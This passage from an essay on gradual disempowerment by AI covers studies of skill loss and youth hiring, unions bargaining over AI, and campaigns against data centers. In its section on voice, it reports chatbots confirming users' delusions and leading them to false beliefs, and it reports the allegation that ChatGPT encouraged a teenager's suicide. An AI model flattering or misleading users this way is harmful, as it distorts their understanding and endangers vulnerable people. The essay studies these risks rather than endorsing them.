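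The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check a machine's work. Programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four participants who had it write everything scored 39 percent on average, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65 percent. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been keener to learn.

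Shen and Tamkin studied an hour of work and gave the quiz immediately afterward. Their participants didn't need to know the library for a job, and the assistant was an older chatbot, GPT-4o. Newer tools that carry out whole tasks leave even less for programmers to do, so programmers might learn less, or might no longer need to know the library.

Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together many of them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students and gave some of them a GPT-4 tutor. Compared with a control group, students whose tutor gave answers did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In trials with a total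 of 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues also found that people who had AI help did worse once it was gone, mainly those who had asked for solutions. But in a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, those who had used an assistant did better on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week.

Fan concluded that none of this supports a claim about the whole population in either direction, so a general decline in human skill is still a conjecture. The experiments that measure learning are small, and the companies with records of millions of conversations don't know what their users can do without help. One analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, found that in about 47 percent the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. That is consistent with a great loss of learning, but the students may have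 studied the answers afterward.

The evidence is stronger on why people might not notice such a decline. After ChatGPT appeared, students on a large online learning platform spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. Their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised work, so a teacher who saw only the unsupervised work would have thought the students were improving. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who had used AI found the tasks easier than the others did. A few later blamed themselves and not the assistant, writing that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they had already taken a quiz that exposed those gaps, and most jobs do not include one.

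A doctor who loses a skill by relying on AI can remember having had it, but a student who relied on AI and never learned to find errors in code has no earlier ability to compare with. If her classmates used the same tools, she cannot discover what she is missing by comparing herself with them either.

People also want AI's help, and those who do would be unlikely to join a campaign against it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, even after a strict warning.

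Losing a skill does not always harm a person, either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill makes people less able to run their own lives only if they needed it to understand the world or to act on what they value. For those purposes, people probably need to be able to tell when a machine is wrong, but probably don't need to remember the commands of a programming library.

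### The people nobody hired

People whose work becomes less needed are easier to count, because employers keep payroll records. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have used these records to track American workers in jobs that vary in how much of the work AI could do. In an update published in August 2026, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The first version of the study, a year earlier, had put a similar gap at 13 percent. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement," so the economists don't claim that AI has made workers in general unnecessary.

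It is also uncertain whether AI caused the gap. Many of the jobs AI can do are office jobs that people can do from home, and since the pandemic employers may have become less willing to hire beginners they cannot train in person. In that case, young people would have lost ground in much the same occupations even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors reported in 2025 that their result was not explained solely by jobs suited to remote work, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Both causes may contribute, with AI giving employers another reason not to train beginners they were already reluctant to supervise.

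These young people would have a hard time finding one another. Suppose 500 graduates apply for 100 jobs every year, and employers offer only 81 jobs after they adopt AI. They now turn down 419 people instead of 400. Of those 419, 19 would have had a job in an ordinary year, but none of the 419 can tell whether she is among the 19. A rejected applicant picked at random has a less than 5 percent chance of being one of them.

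The losers here never find out who they are, whereas those in the example with the 100 workers found out too late. Each of the 19 has lost something large, perhaps the start of a career, yet she has no better evidence of it than the 400 people the employers would have rejected anyway. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, she can see that she is out of work but cannot show that anyone did this to her.

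When a factory lays off 19 people, they know the date, who made the decision, and each other's phone numbers. Union members can also call their union, and some employed workers have organized over AI. People who were never hired, by contrast, share no workplace, and many will have taken other jobs or gone back to school. Olson's remark that the unemployed do not gather in one place applies even more to them. An employer who wants to cut staff without resistance therefore has a reason to do it by not replacing people who leave.

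Graduates of the same course are not completely scattered, however, because they often stay in touch and compare rejections. A university can also show them that their difficulty is common by publishing how many of its graduates found work. They would then feel less isolated, but they still would not know whether to blame AI.

Losing relevance and losing skill can also reinforce each other. Fan cites several economists who worry that if machines take over the simple tasks through which beginners learn a trade, the next generation will have no way to become experts. This is plausible, but it would take years to show up in employment figures.

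### Voice

Evidence about voice is the hardest to find. In the closest large study, Sharma and colleagues examined how often private conversations with an AI chatbot could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not her own, or act against her values. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is worthless scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or she might know the facts but let the assistant talk her out of caring about them. Or she might know what she thinks but, because she is busy, ask the assistant to write her comment to the planning authority, and send in something that doesn't express her view. In this last case, she is still able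 to speak for herself but hasn't done so.

The researchers had other AI models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 1,300, the assistant seriously risked distorting the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had come to believe something false, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against her own values. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would amount to 76,000 conversations daily. Serious or moderate risks were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in around 8 percent of them, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

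Users who sent a message written by the assistant sometimes regretted it immediately and told the assistant "it wasn't me." Those who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly kept believing in it. So the people the chatbot misled most were the least likely to complain. The study also found that users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did average conversations. A company that trains its assistants to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and it would not learn this from their ratings.

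These figures have limits. They mostly measure risk rather than harm, because the researchers usually could not see what a user did after the conversation ended. When the researchers compared the AI raters with people, over 95 percent of the AI ratings were within one level of the human one. But the scale had only four levels, so the AI raters could still have called many moderate cases severe. The thumbs-up figures come only from users who chose to leave a rating. Risky conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why, and the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

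More importantly, the study is about whether people form and express their own views, not whether institutions still need to listen to them. The two are connected, because citizens who no longer know what they think cannot put much pressure on a government, but chat logs cannot show whether anyone in power was paying attention.

The nearest evidence for this is about oil. A government funded mainly by oil needs less from its taxpayers, much as one funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on such income. Norway was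 a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore gives some reason to worry about new or weak democracies, and much less reason to worry about old ones.

Smuha describes a smaller change that could already be happening inside governments. Officials who use AI to help decide who receives a benefit or who may have cheated on their taxes are still legally responsible for the decision. But if an official has a long backlog and does not understand how the system reached its result, he has little reason to do more than approve it. A citizen who appeals to the official's judgment may then find that the official did not exercise any. Smuha presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it occurs.

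No study shows that a democratic government listens less to its citizens because AI has made them less necessary, so this loss is still a conjecture. If it happened, it would be hard to recognize, since people could still vote, write to their representatives and sign petitions. But in one respect it would be easier to oppose politically than job losses, because nearly all citizens would lose together and would not first have to work out which of them were victims.

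### The three losses compared

The table gives a rough judgment of how far each kind of dispersion applies to each loss. The entries on voice mostly describe what would happen if the loss occurred.

| | Skill | Relevance | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person loses only a little | Partly: small day by day, but large for a patient or over a career | No: a missed start in a career is a large loss | Yes: one citizen has little influence to begin with |
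| People don't know they have lost anything | Yes: good assisted work hides the decline | Partly: they know they have no job, but not that AI is the reason | Yes: the formal rights stay the same |
| People don't know who else has lost | Partly: colleagues could compare notes but seldom test themselves | Yes for people never hired, no for people laid off together | Yes for misled chatbot users, no if all citizens lose influence |
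| Nobody is clearly to blame | Yes: users chose the tool and blame themselves | Yes: AI, remote work and a weak résumé are all possible causes | Yes: no single decision brings it about |
| The loss comes late | Yes: it may show only when the tool fails or is absent | Partly: the first rejection is immediate, the effect on a career is not | Yes: it could take many years |
| Nobody can tell beforehand who will lose | Partly: it depends on how each person uses the tool | Yes: and people never hired may not find out afterward | No: nearly everyone would |
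| The harmful product also benefits people | Yes: it makes work easier | Partly: workers who keep their jobs may gain, and so may customers | Yes: users rated the riskier conversations more highly |

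## Which workers have organized over AI, and why those?

The workers who have won the best-known concessions over AI had strong unions long before AI threatened them. Screenwriters and screen actors founded theirs in 1933, and the East Coast dockworkers' union dates from 1892. These workers only had to get an existing organization to take up AI, rather than solve Olson's problem from the beginning.

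Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days starting in May 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and ended its strike after 118 days. Both strikes were partly about AI, but the writers and actors also wanted more money from streaming.

The Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for the guild's members, lists what the writers won. AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work, so a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated script and pay her only the smaller fee for a rewrite. The studio has to tell her if any material it gives her came from AI, and it can't make her use AI herself. The studios did not concede that they need permission to train AI systems on scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they do.

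The actors were more worried about digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face or voice. Under the terms described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a producer normally has to give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her and needs her consent again for each new project, but the employer still owns the replica.

### Why members stayed out

SAG-AFTRA has 160,000 members, according to TAG24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*, so hardly anyone would notice if one actor missed the picket line. The union depends on rewards and penalties for individuals, as Olson would expect of a group that large.

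In a strike notice, SAG-AFTRA warned members that they could face discipline if they worked for the studios. It also warned nonmembers that it would refuse to admit them later if they did the strikers' work. The Writers Guild made a similar threat, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. Refusing admission is an unusually strong penalty because it works on people the union does not yet represent. A beginner who took a few days' paid work during the strike might lose most of a career.

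The writers' strike rules left members little room to work secretly for struck companies. Hanson Bridgett's *The WGA's Strike Rules Provide Guidance on What is Allowed and Prohibited* explains that members could not finish a script already started for a struck company or meet with one to discuss future work. For a possible strike at public television the following year, the Writers Guild of America's *2024 PBS Strike Rules* (2024) required members to picket and to report anyone they believed was strikebreaking. The guild later asked its members to uphold penalties against four writers, as TheWrap's *WGA Urges Members to Discipline 4 Writers for 2023 Strike Violations* reports.

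Health insurance gives members a reason to stay loyal between strikes. According to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *SAG-AFTRA Health Benefits*, an actor qualifies for the union's plan if she earns $28,090 in a year from covered work, or works 108 days. So she has her own reason to turn down nonunion jobs, which the union forbids anyway.

The same benefit can make a strike harder to sustain, since people on strike stop earning toward their coverage. After a later strike against video game companies, the actors' plan credited participants with some of the earnings they had lost, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Summary of Material Modifications* (2026). But after dozens of the Writers Guild's own staff went on strike against the guild in February 2026, their union said they had lost their health insurance, according to NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026).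 Their demands included protection from AI.

| Workers | Length of strike | Terms on AI or automation | Reasons to stay loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | 148 days in 2023 | AI is not a writer; studios must disclose AI material and can't require writers to use AI | Discipline, threat to exclude strikebreakers, health and pension plans |
| Screen actors | 118 days in 2023 | Consent and, in most cases, payment for digital replicas | Much the same, plus a rule against nonunion work anywhere |
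| Video game performers | Nearly 11 months, from July 2024 to June 2025 | Consent and disclosure for replicas; performers can suspend consent during a strike | The same union and health plan as screen actors |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Three days in October 2024; the two sides settled automation in January 2025 | No fully automated terminals; some new equipment must come with new jobs | Seniority and, in many ports, hiring through the union |

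The dockworkers' dispute was about cranes and gates, some of which use no AI. Their contract still belongs in the comparison because it limits machines that could replace people.

All four cases fit Olson's theory, but they also share other advantages. An actor can easily recognize her own face, and each union faced an association or group of employers that could settle on behalf of the main companies at once. Famous strikers also attract television coverage. Any of these advantages could explain the results as well as selective incentives do, so comparing these workers with people who do similar work without a union is more useful.

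### The same work without a union

American law treats a screenwriter on a studio project as an employee, so the studio gets the copyright and the writer can bargain through a union. A novelist keeps her copyright but counts as an independent business. Most freelance translators and illustrators also count as independent businesses, so a court may treat them as a cartel if they agree to refuse work below a certain rate.

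Competition authorities have stopped people in neighboring trades from setting fees collectively. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the International Association of Conference Interpreters to stop fixing fees for work in the United States. In 2004 Ireland's competition authority stopped the actors' union from setting minimum fees for voice-over work in advertisements, and the Irish parliament did not exempt those actors until 2017. During that time, a voice actor in Los Angeles could strike over much the same job.

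The law is becoming less strict. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race in a dispute over pay even if they were independent contractors. In the same year the European Commission issued guidelines that allow many self-employed people who work alone to bargain jointly. But testing the rules is itself a collective good, because a freelancer who does so risks a lawsuit on behalf of everybody else.

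Freelancers have reported losses from AI for some time. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed its members, and 26 percent of the illustrators and 36 percent of the translators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI (software that produces text or images). People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. The Society could do little about these losses through bargaining, but it could publish the figures, advise members on contracts and lobby the government.

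Legalizing joint bargaining would not be enough, because translators would still be in the position of Olson's farmers. If a thousand of them refuse to correct machine translations for half their old rate, one who accepts gets more work, and her colleagues have no benefit, such as a health plan, to withhold from her. An agency can also send the job to another country in a few seconds. Book illustrators are in the same position, but an artist who draws for an animation studio may belong to the Animation Guild, which can strike.

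Entry-level applicants have even less leverage. They have no employer to bargain with, no work to withhold, and no vote in a union election at a company that never hired them. A union could bargain for trainee places on their behalf, but its current members would have to care enough to give up something else in exchange.

Most employees are closer to the freelancers than to the actors, because they don't belong to a union. About one American worker in ten does, and in private companies about 6 percent do, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, has collected hundreds of clauses on technology from American union contracts, many of them older than today's AI. The collection shows what unions can win, but it doesn't measure how many contracts deal with AI. Even if every American union contract did, most office workers would not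 be covered by one.

### What the next contracts added

The Hollywood unions bargained again in 2026, this time without a strike, and the actors got the most on AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes many fixes to the 2023 terms. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, so the new contract protects these replicas in the same way as scanned ones. From July 2027, producers will also need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the actor into another language.

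The biggest argument was over "synthetics," AI-generated characters that look like real people but copy no particular actor. The union had been expected to ask producers to pay as much for a synthetic as an actor would have earned, so that synthetics would not be cheaper. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider this because they had no established use of synthetics yet. They agreed instead that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value," and that they will notify the union and bargain first. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages that may exceed the actor's wage.

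Nobody has defined "significant additional value," so an arbitrator will probably have to define it. The union's chief negotiator called the clause a very strong disincentive, though not quite a ban. A vague rule may work well while synthetics are rare and each one attracts attention. It will be harder to enforce if producers want thousands of them for small parts.

The writers added very little on AI in their 2026 contract. Studios must now notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment but can't insist on it. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* covers AI in two sentences and the health fund in several tables. The fund will get at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies.

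Selective incentives have a drawback here that Olson did not emphasize. The union needs the health plan to hold its members together, so it has to use bargaining power to keep the plan going. The writers' plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*, partly because work disappeared after the strike. The writers had struck in part over AI, and three years later the damage to their insurance left them less able to press the issue again.

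About 19 percent of eligible actors voted on their contract, and more than 90 percent of those who voted approved it (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The low turnout resembles the empty union meetings that Olson described.

### Protection for whom?

Unions may use their strength mainly to protect people who already have jobs. The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed this idea in *The Insider-Outsider Theory of Employment and Unemployment* (1988). An employer who replaces an experienced employee has to find and train someone new, and may owe severance. Insiders, the existing employees, can also refuse to help newcomers who undercut them. These costs let insiders keep their wages above what outsiders would accept.

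For example, suppose a newcomer would do a job for $60,000 a year, and replacing the current worker would cost $15,000 in the first year. The employer would save money that year by replacing her only if she asked for more than $75,000. The unemployed newcomer would take $65,000, but nobody offers it to him. A union can raise the replacement cost further by threatening to strike if the employer dismisses anyone.

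The synthetics clause does not fit this theory very well. It protects human roles, including those the producer has not yet cast, so an actor who starts work in 2029 could benefit as much as a star. Writers who have never sold a script also gain from the rule that AI is not a writer.

Other terms do favor insiders. If the guild ever obtains payment when a studio licenses old scripts for training, the money will go to people who have already written something, while the resulting model may compete with new writers. The dubbing rule gives the decision to the actor on screen, who may agree in return for a fee. The voice actor abroad who would have dubbed her has no say.

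The writers' health plan shows the problem most clearly, although AI is not the direct cause. In July 2027 the earnings needed to qualify will rise to $53,773, compared with about $48,900 under the old formula. A writer who earns $50,000 that year will not qualify unless she can use credits from earlier years. The studios will still pay 16.75 percent of her earnings, or $8,375, into the fund, which will help insure more successful colleagues. The guild can correctly reply that the plan needed rescuing, and that a writer has to earn nearly $190,000 before the contributions on her earnings cover the average cost of care. But the writers just below the threshold are likely to be newer or less successful.

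New performers usually qualify to join SAG-AFTRA by doing work its contracts cover, and three days as a background actor is enough, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Membership Benefits*. Crowd scenes are therefore one way into the profession, but they are also an obvious place for producers to use replicas. The consent rule helps background actors who are hired and scanned, but it doesn't help those whom producers no longer need to hire.

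So the objection is partly right. The unions have won some protection for the job itself, which newcomers share, and some for the people who hold it now. But Lindbeck and Snower's insiders were strong because other people could not easily replace them. AI may weaken both insiders and outsiders if it can do the work without much training and is unaffected by hostility from staff.

### Does a strike still hurt?

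Kulveit and colleagues warned that a strike loses its force when the employer can do without the strikers. Suppose an employer still depends on 1,000 workers who each earn $400 a day, and they strike for a raise that would cost it $20 million in total, or $20,000 per worker. If the strike costs the employer $1 million a day, its losses equal the cost of the raise after 20 days. By then each worker has given up $8,000 in wages to gain $20,000.

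Now suppose AI lets the employer keep most of its business running during a strike, so that the strike costs it only $200,000 a day. It would then have to last 100 days to do the same damage, and each worker would give up $40,000. The strike is no longer worth holding, even though the workers are as united as before and AI has not replaced all of them.

The dockworkers needed to strike for only three days because ships and cargo back up immediately and other ports cannot take them all. Game companies could hold out much longer because a game takes years to make and needs voices for only part of that time, and the strike exempted some titles already in production. AI had little to do with this difference, but the difference suggests that performers would have less leverage if AI made them easier to do without.

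The clearest attempt to use AI in place of performers during a strike came in May 2025, when the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that a company it had a contract with had replaced performers' work without bargaining. The character did not break the strike, and the performers won new AI terms within weeks, but the episode showed that the technology was good enough for a major release.

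Screen actors had a similar weakness in their contract. Their union acknowledged in a 2024 bulletin that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. The union insisted that this would not prevent a strong strike, but in 2026 it won a ban on using replicas during a strike wherever the producer needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

That ban may be weaker than it looks. It does not cover synthetics, which copy no particular actor and have separate rules. Strikes over a new contract also tend to begin after the old one expires. American employers must generally keep most of the old terms only until negotiations deadlock, so in a long strike a producer might argue that the ban no longer applied.

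None of this is evidence that AI has already defeated a strike. It is harder to tell why 2026 was calm. John August, who helped lead the writers' negotiations, told the Los Angeles Times (*Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios*, 2026) that members were relieved to avoid a strike "in the midst of this contraction." Studios were producing less and had less need of writers, which weakens a strike for the same reason AI would. The actors' chief negotiator was more optimistic, saying that the 2023 strikes had made the studios easier to deal with. He may be right, since a union that has recently shown it will strike can sometimes get what it wants without striking again.

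### Employees whom the laboratories need

Unlike freelance translators, the engineers and researchers who build AI are few, and employers compete to hire them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that this scarcity gives them power to influence what companies build. Reis cites the Google employees who pressed the company in 2018 to abandon Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense. Google decided not to renew the contract.

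These employees come close to what Olson called an intermediate group. When a senior researcher resigns, her colleagues and rival companies notice. Some employees also believe that AI could cause human extinction, and people who see a possible loss as unlimited may act even when their own influence is tiny.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees had strong private reasons to act together. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving, and a planned sale of their own shares was in doubt while Altman was gone. The episode shows that laboratory employees can win quickly, but it gives little evidence about whether they would do so for the public.

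A better test came in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, and planned to give another $25 million. He backed out after what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from employees. They were angry after the fund helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Few of the employees stood to gain personally from stopping the donation.

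Their success was limited. The first $25 million had already gone to the fund. Ron Conway, another donor, also distanced himself from the fund that autumn, so Brockman may have had reasons besides his staff. A donation is also easier to cancel than a product that earns money.

Employees at AI laboratories have also used open letters, including one in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier." A signed letter takes little effort to organize, and it can show a hesitant employee how many colleagues agree with her. But it puts much less pressure on a company than a credible threat to resign.

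Employers have selective incentives of their own. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed the practice in 2024. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Reis also notes signs that technology workers have resisted military contracts less in recent years.

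Laboratory employees may also lose their leverage. Laboratories are trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed they will need fewer researchers. Those employees would then have the same problem as the game performers, but without a union contract.

### Bargaining over skill

Most of what these groups won concerns pay, consent and jobs. The directors came closest to bargaining over skill. Their 2026 contract includes an employer-funded program to help directors adapt to AI, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The program should help them learn new tools, but it is not designed to maintain the skills they use without AI.

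Some of the writers' terms may protect skill indirectly. A writer who can refuse to use AI can keep practicing her craft, although she may still choose the software when a deadline is close. Studios must already employ two writers during production, in addition to the person in charge, on some shows. The 2026 contract extends this rule to more streaming and pay-television shows, which gives more writers a chance to learn how a script becomes a show. The companies will also pay $275,000 a year to train future showrunners, or $1.1 million over the contract, while the health fund will receive nearly 300 times as much.

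Unions have good reasons for these priorities. A member knows when she has lost her insurance and can compare this year's pay with last year's, but she is much less likely to notice that she has become worse at judging scripts.

A union could still ask for something practical. After the results from the Polish clinics, for instance, a doctors' union might demand regular days on which its members work with the software off, to stay in practice and check whether they are getting worse. This would cost a hospital fairly little, but the doctors would have to ask for a test that might embarrass them. Their patients have more to lose but would not take part in the negotiations.

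## How far have residents, parents and voters checked the AI industry?

People who don't belong to a union can still sign a petition, sue a company or vote. Americans have done all three over AI, with enough success to cast doubt on the idea that a scattered public cannot defend itself.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. They chose to restrict data centers in every case but one. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) includes an estimate from the group Data Center Resistance that tech companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, but even if the gap were much smaller, the result would be hard to explain for anyone who expects concentrated interests to win.

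### People who live next door

A data center may serve users worldwide, but its noise and its demand for land and water mostly affect people nearby. A few residents can therefore have a great deal at stake.

Suppose that a proposed data center would take $15,000 off the value of each of 40 nearby houses and add a dollar a year to the electricity bills of two million households across the state. A campaign against it would cost $10,000. If the campaign were certain to work, any one of the 40 owners would gain even by paying for it alone, which makes them what Olson called a privileged group. If it had an even chance of working, it would be worth $7,500 to each owner, and two of them could split the cost and still gain. The two million households would lose $2 million a year, more than three times the owners' total loss, but none of them has a reason to give more than a few dollars. If the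 40 owners stop the data center, the other households benefit without contributing.

Real campaigns have followed a similar pattern. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) recounts how the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February 2026. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80 percent of voters overturned them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. In *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers*, Jordan and Stoll (2025) report that a petition with more than 20,000 signatures helped persuade officials in Prince George's County, Maryland, to pause new proposals for 180 days. They also describe how the Tucson, Arizona, city council voted unanimously against a $3.6 billion Amazon project after months of protest, though the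 company may still find a way to build it.

Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives counts from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition blocked six projects and delayed ten, worth $64 billion in total. Between March and June 2025, it blocked eight and delayed nine, worth $98 billion in total. More than half of these projects were only delayed. Developers were also proposing far more data centers by then, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that a given project had become easier to stop.

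Residents have another advantage that depends little on their numbers. A developer usually needs a town's permission to build, and often needs the council to change the zoning first. In those cases, the project can't go ahead unless the town acts, so inaction, which protects most industries from their critics, works against this one. An employer, by contrast, doesn't need anyone's permission to replace junior staff with software.

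### From one town to the next

The local campaigns began separately and gradually became connected. Mother Jones traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's xAI over pollution from its data center. Memphis cannot be the only origin, because Data Center Watch was already tracking opposition in 2023, a year before xAI announced its plans there. By early 2025, Data Center Watch had counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and community groups signed a letter organized by Food & Water Watch, calling on Congress for a national halt to new data centers.

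Many of the people involved had organized before, and, as with the Hollywood unions, organizations that existed for other reasons took up AI. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent of voters chose to restrict data centers, Black and Latino residents had long been fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks. Black Voters Matter, which already canvassed voters in northern Florida, found that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centers. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organizers at Make the Road Action, says their group knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors.

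This resembles Olson's federation of small groups, but with much weaker ties. A national union can offer its locals a strike fund and expel members who defy it. Towns that oppose data centers mostly share information, which may be enough. Fourteen of the measures on the November ballot would ban data centers above a certain size or power demand, and most use the same limit of 25 megawatts. Campaigners probably copied the rule from other towns. Copying an ordinance takes nothing from the town that wrote it, so campaigners have little reason not to share it.

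Local success can also set towns against one another. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey residents split 40 percent to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. A developer who loses in one town can try the next, which may be poorer or less organized. Mother Jones reports that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color.

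### What the ballot measures changed

Counts of the November measures differ. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives 41 measures, with 40 decided in favor of new limits, while Lundry, who built a website to track them, gives 47 and 46. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm's count of 44 restrictive measures. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) also gives 46 out of 47, but for the whole of 2026. The counts probably differ partly because some are of places and others of ballot questions, and Wilmington alone had four questions. The counters may also have disagreed about whether to include rules that cover all large industrial projects without mentioning data centers.

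By Lundry's count, about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and 73 percent of them chose restrictions. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

But the measures did less than the totals suggest. Ten were advisory, so officials may ignore them. Seven, all in Maine, were temporary pauses. Only four banned data centers of every size. State law also lets many projects with existing approvals go ahead. National Law Review adds that the measures may let owners of existing data centers charge higher rents, because competitors will find it harder to build.

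The 46 wins out of 47 don't show that nearly every American town would vote this way, because citizens started more than half of the measures and were probably more likely to do so where they expected to win. National polls are a better guide to opinion, and they show a smaller but still large majority against local data centers. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 percent of voters opposed having one in their community. Among Republicans in the CBS poll, 62 percent were opposed.

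### What bereaved parents did

Far fewer people took part in the campaign over chatbots and children. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents found long conversations on his phone in which, they allege, ChatGPT had encouraged him. They sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death.

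Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, along with Adam's father and a mother from Texas. In October, California adopted a law that Garcia had supported. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people sue over violations. In November, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

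Parents in general are what Olson called a latent group, with tens of millions of members in the United States alone. The few families who sued had each suffered one of the worst losses a person can, so they had enough reason to act without waiting for other parents. They also had written records of what the chatbot had said. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, they could name the injury and blame a particular company for it, though they still had to persuade a court that the chatbot caused the deaths.

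A lawsuit is also an unusual way to pay for a collective good. Any damages go to the family that sues, while every family benefits if the company makes its product safer. The damages therefore work like Olson's selective incentives, even if these parents did not mainly want money. Injury lawyers commonly take a share of the damages instead of an upfront fee, so a family doesn't have to be rich to sue. One of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, spent much of his career representing people with diseases caused by asbestos before founding a firm to sue social media companies. He could use the same approach against a chatbot company.

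A settlement can cut a public campaign short, because the company pays the family and avoids a judgment that others could rely on. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's case continue and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, but the case later settled and will not produce a final ruling on the question. A legislature can go further than a settlement, but companies have more influence there. On the day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the companion chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that the industry had opposed and that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

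### When acting takes a minute

Residents near a data center site and families who have lost a child are small groups with large stakes, so Olson would expect them to act. His theory less easily explains why hundreds of thousands of people voted on data centers, since most had little to gain individually.

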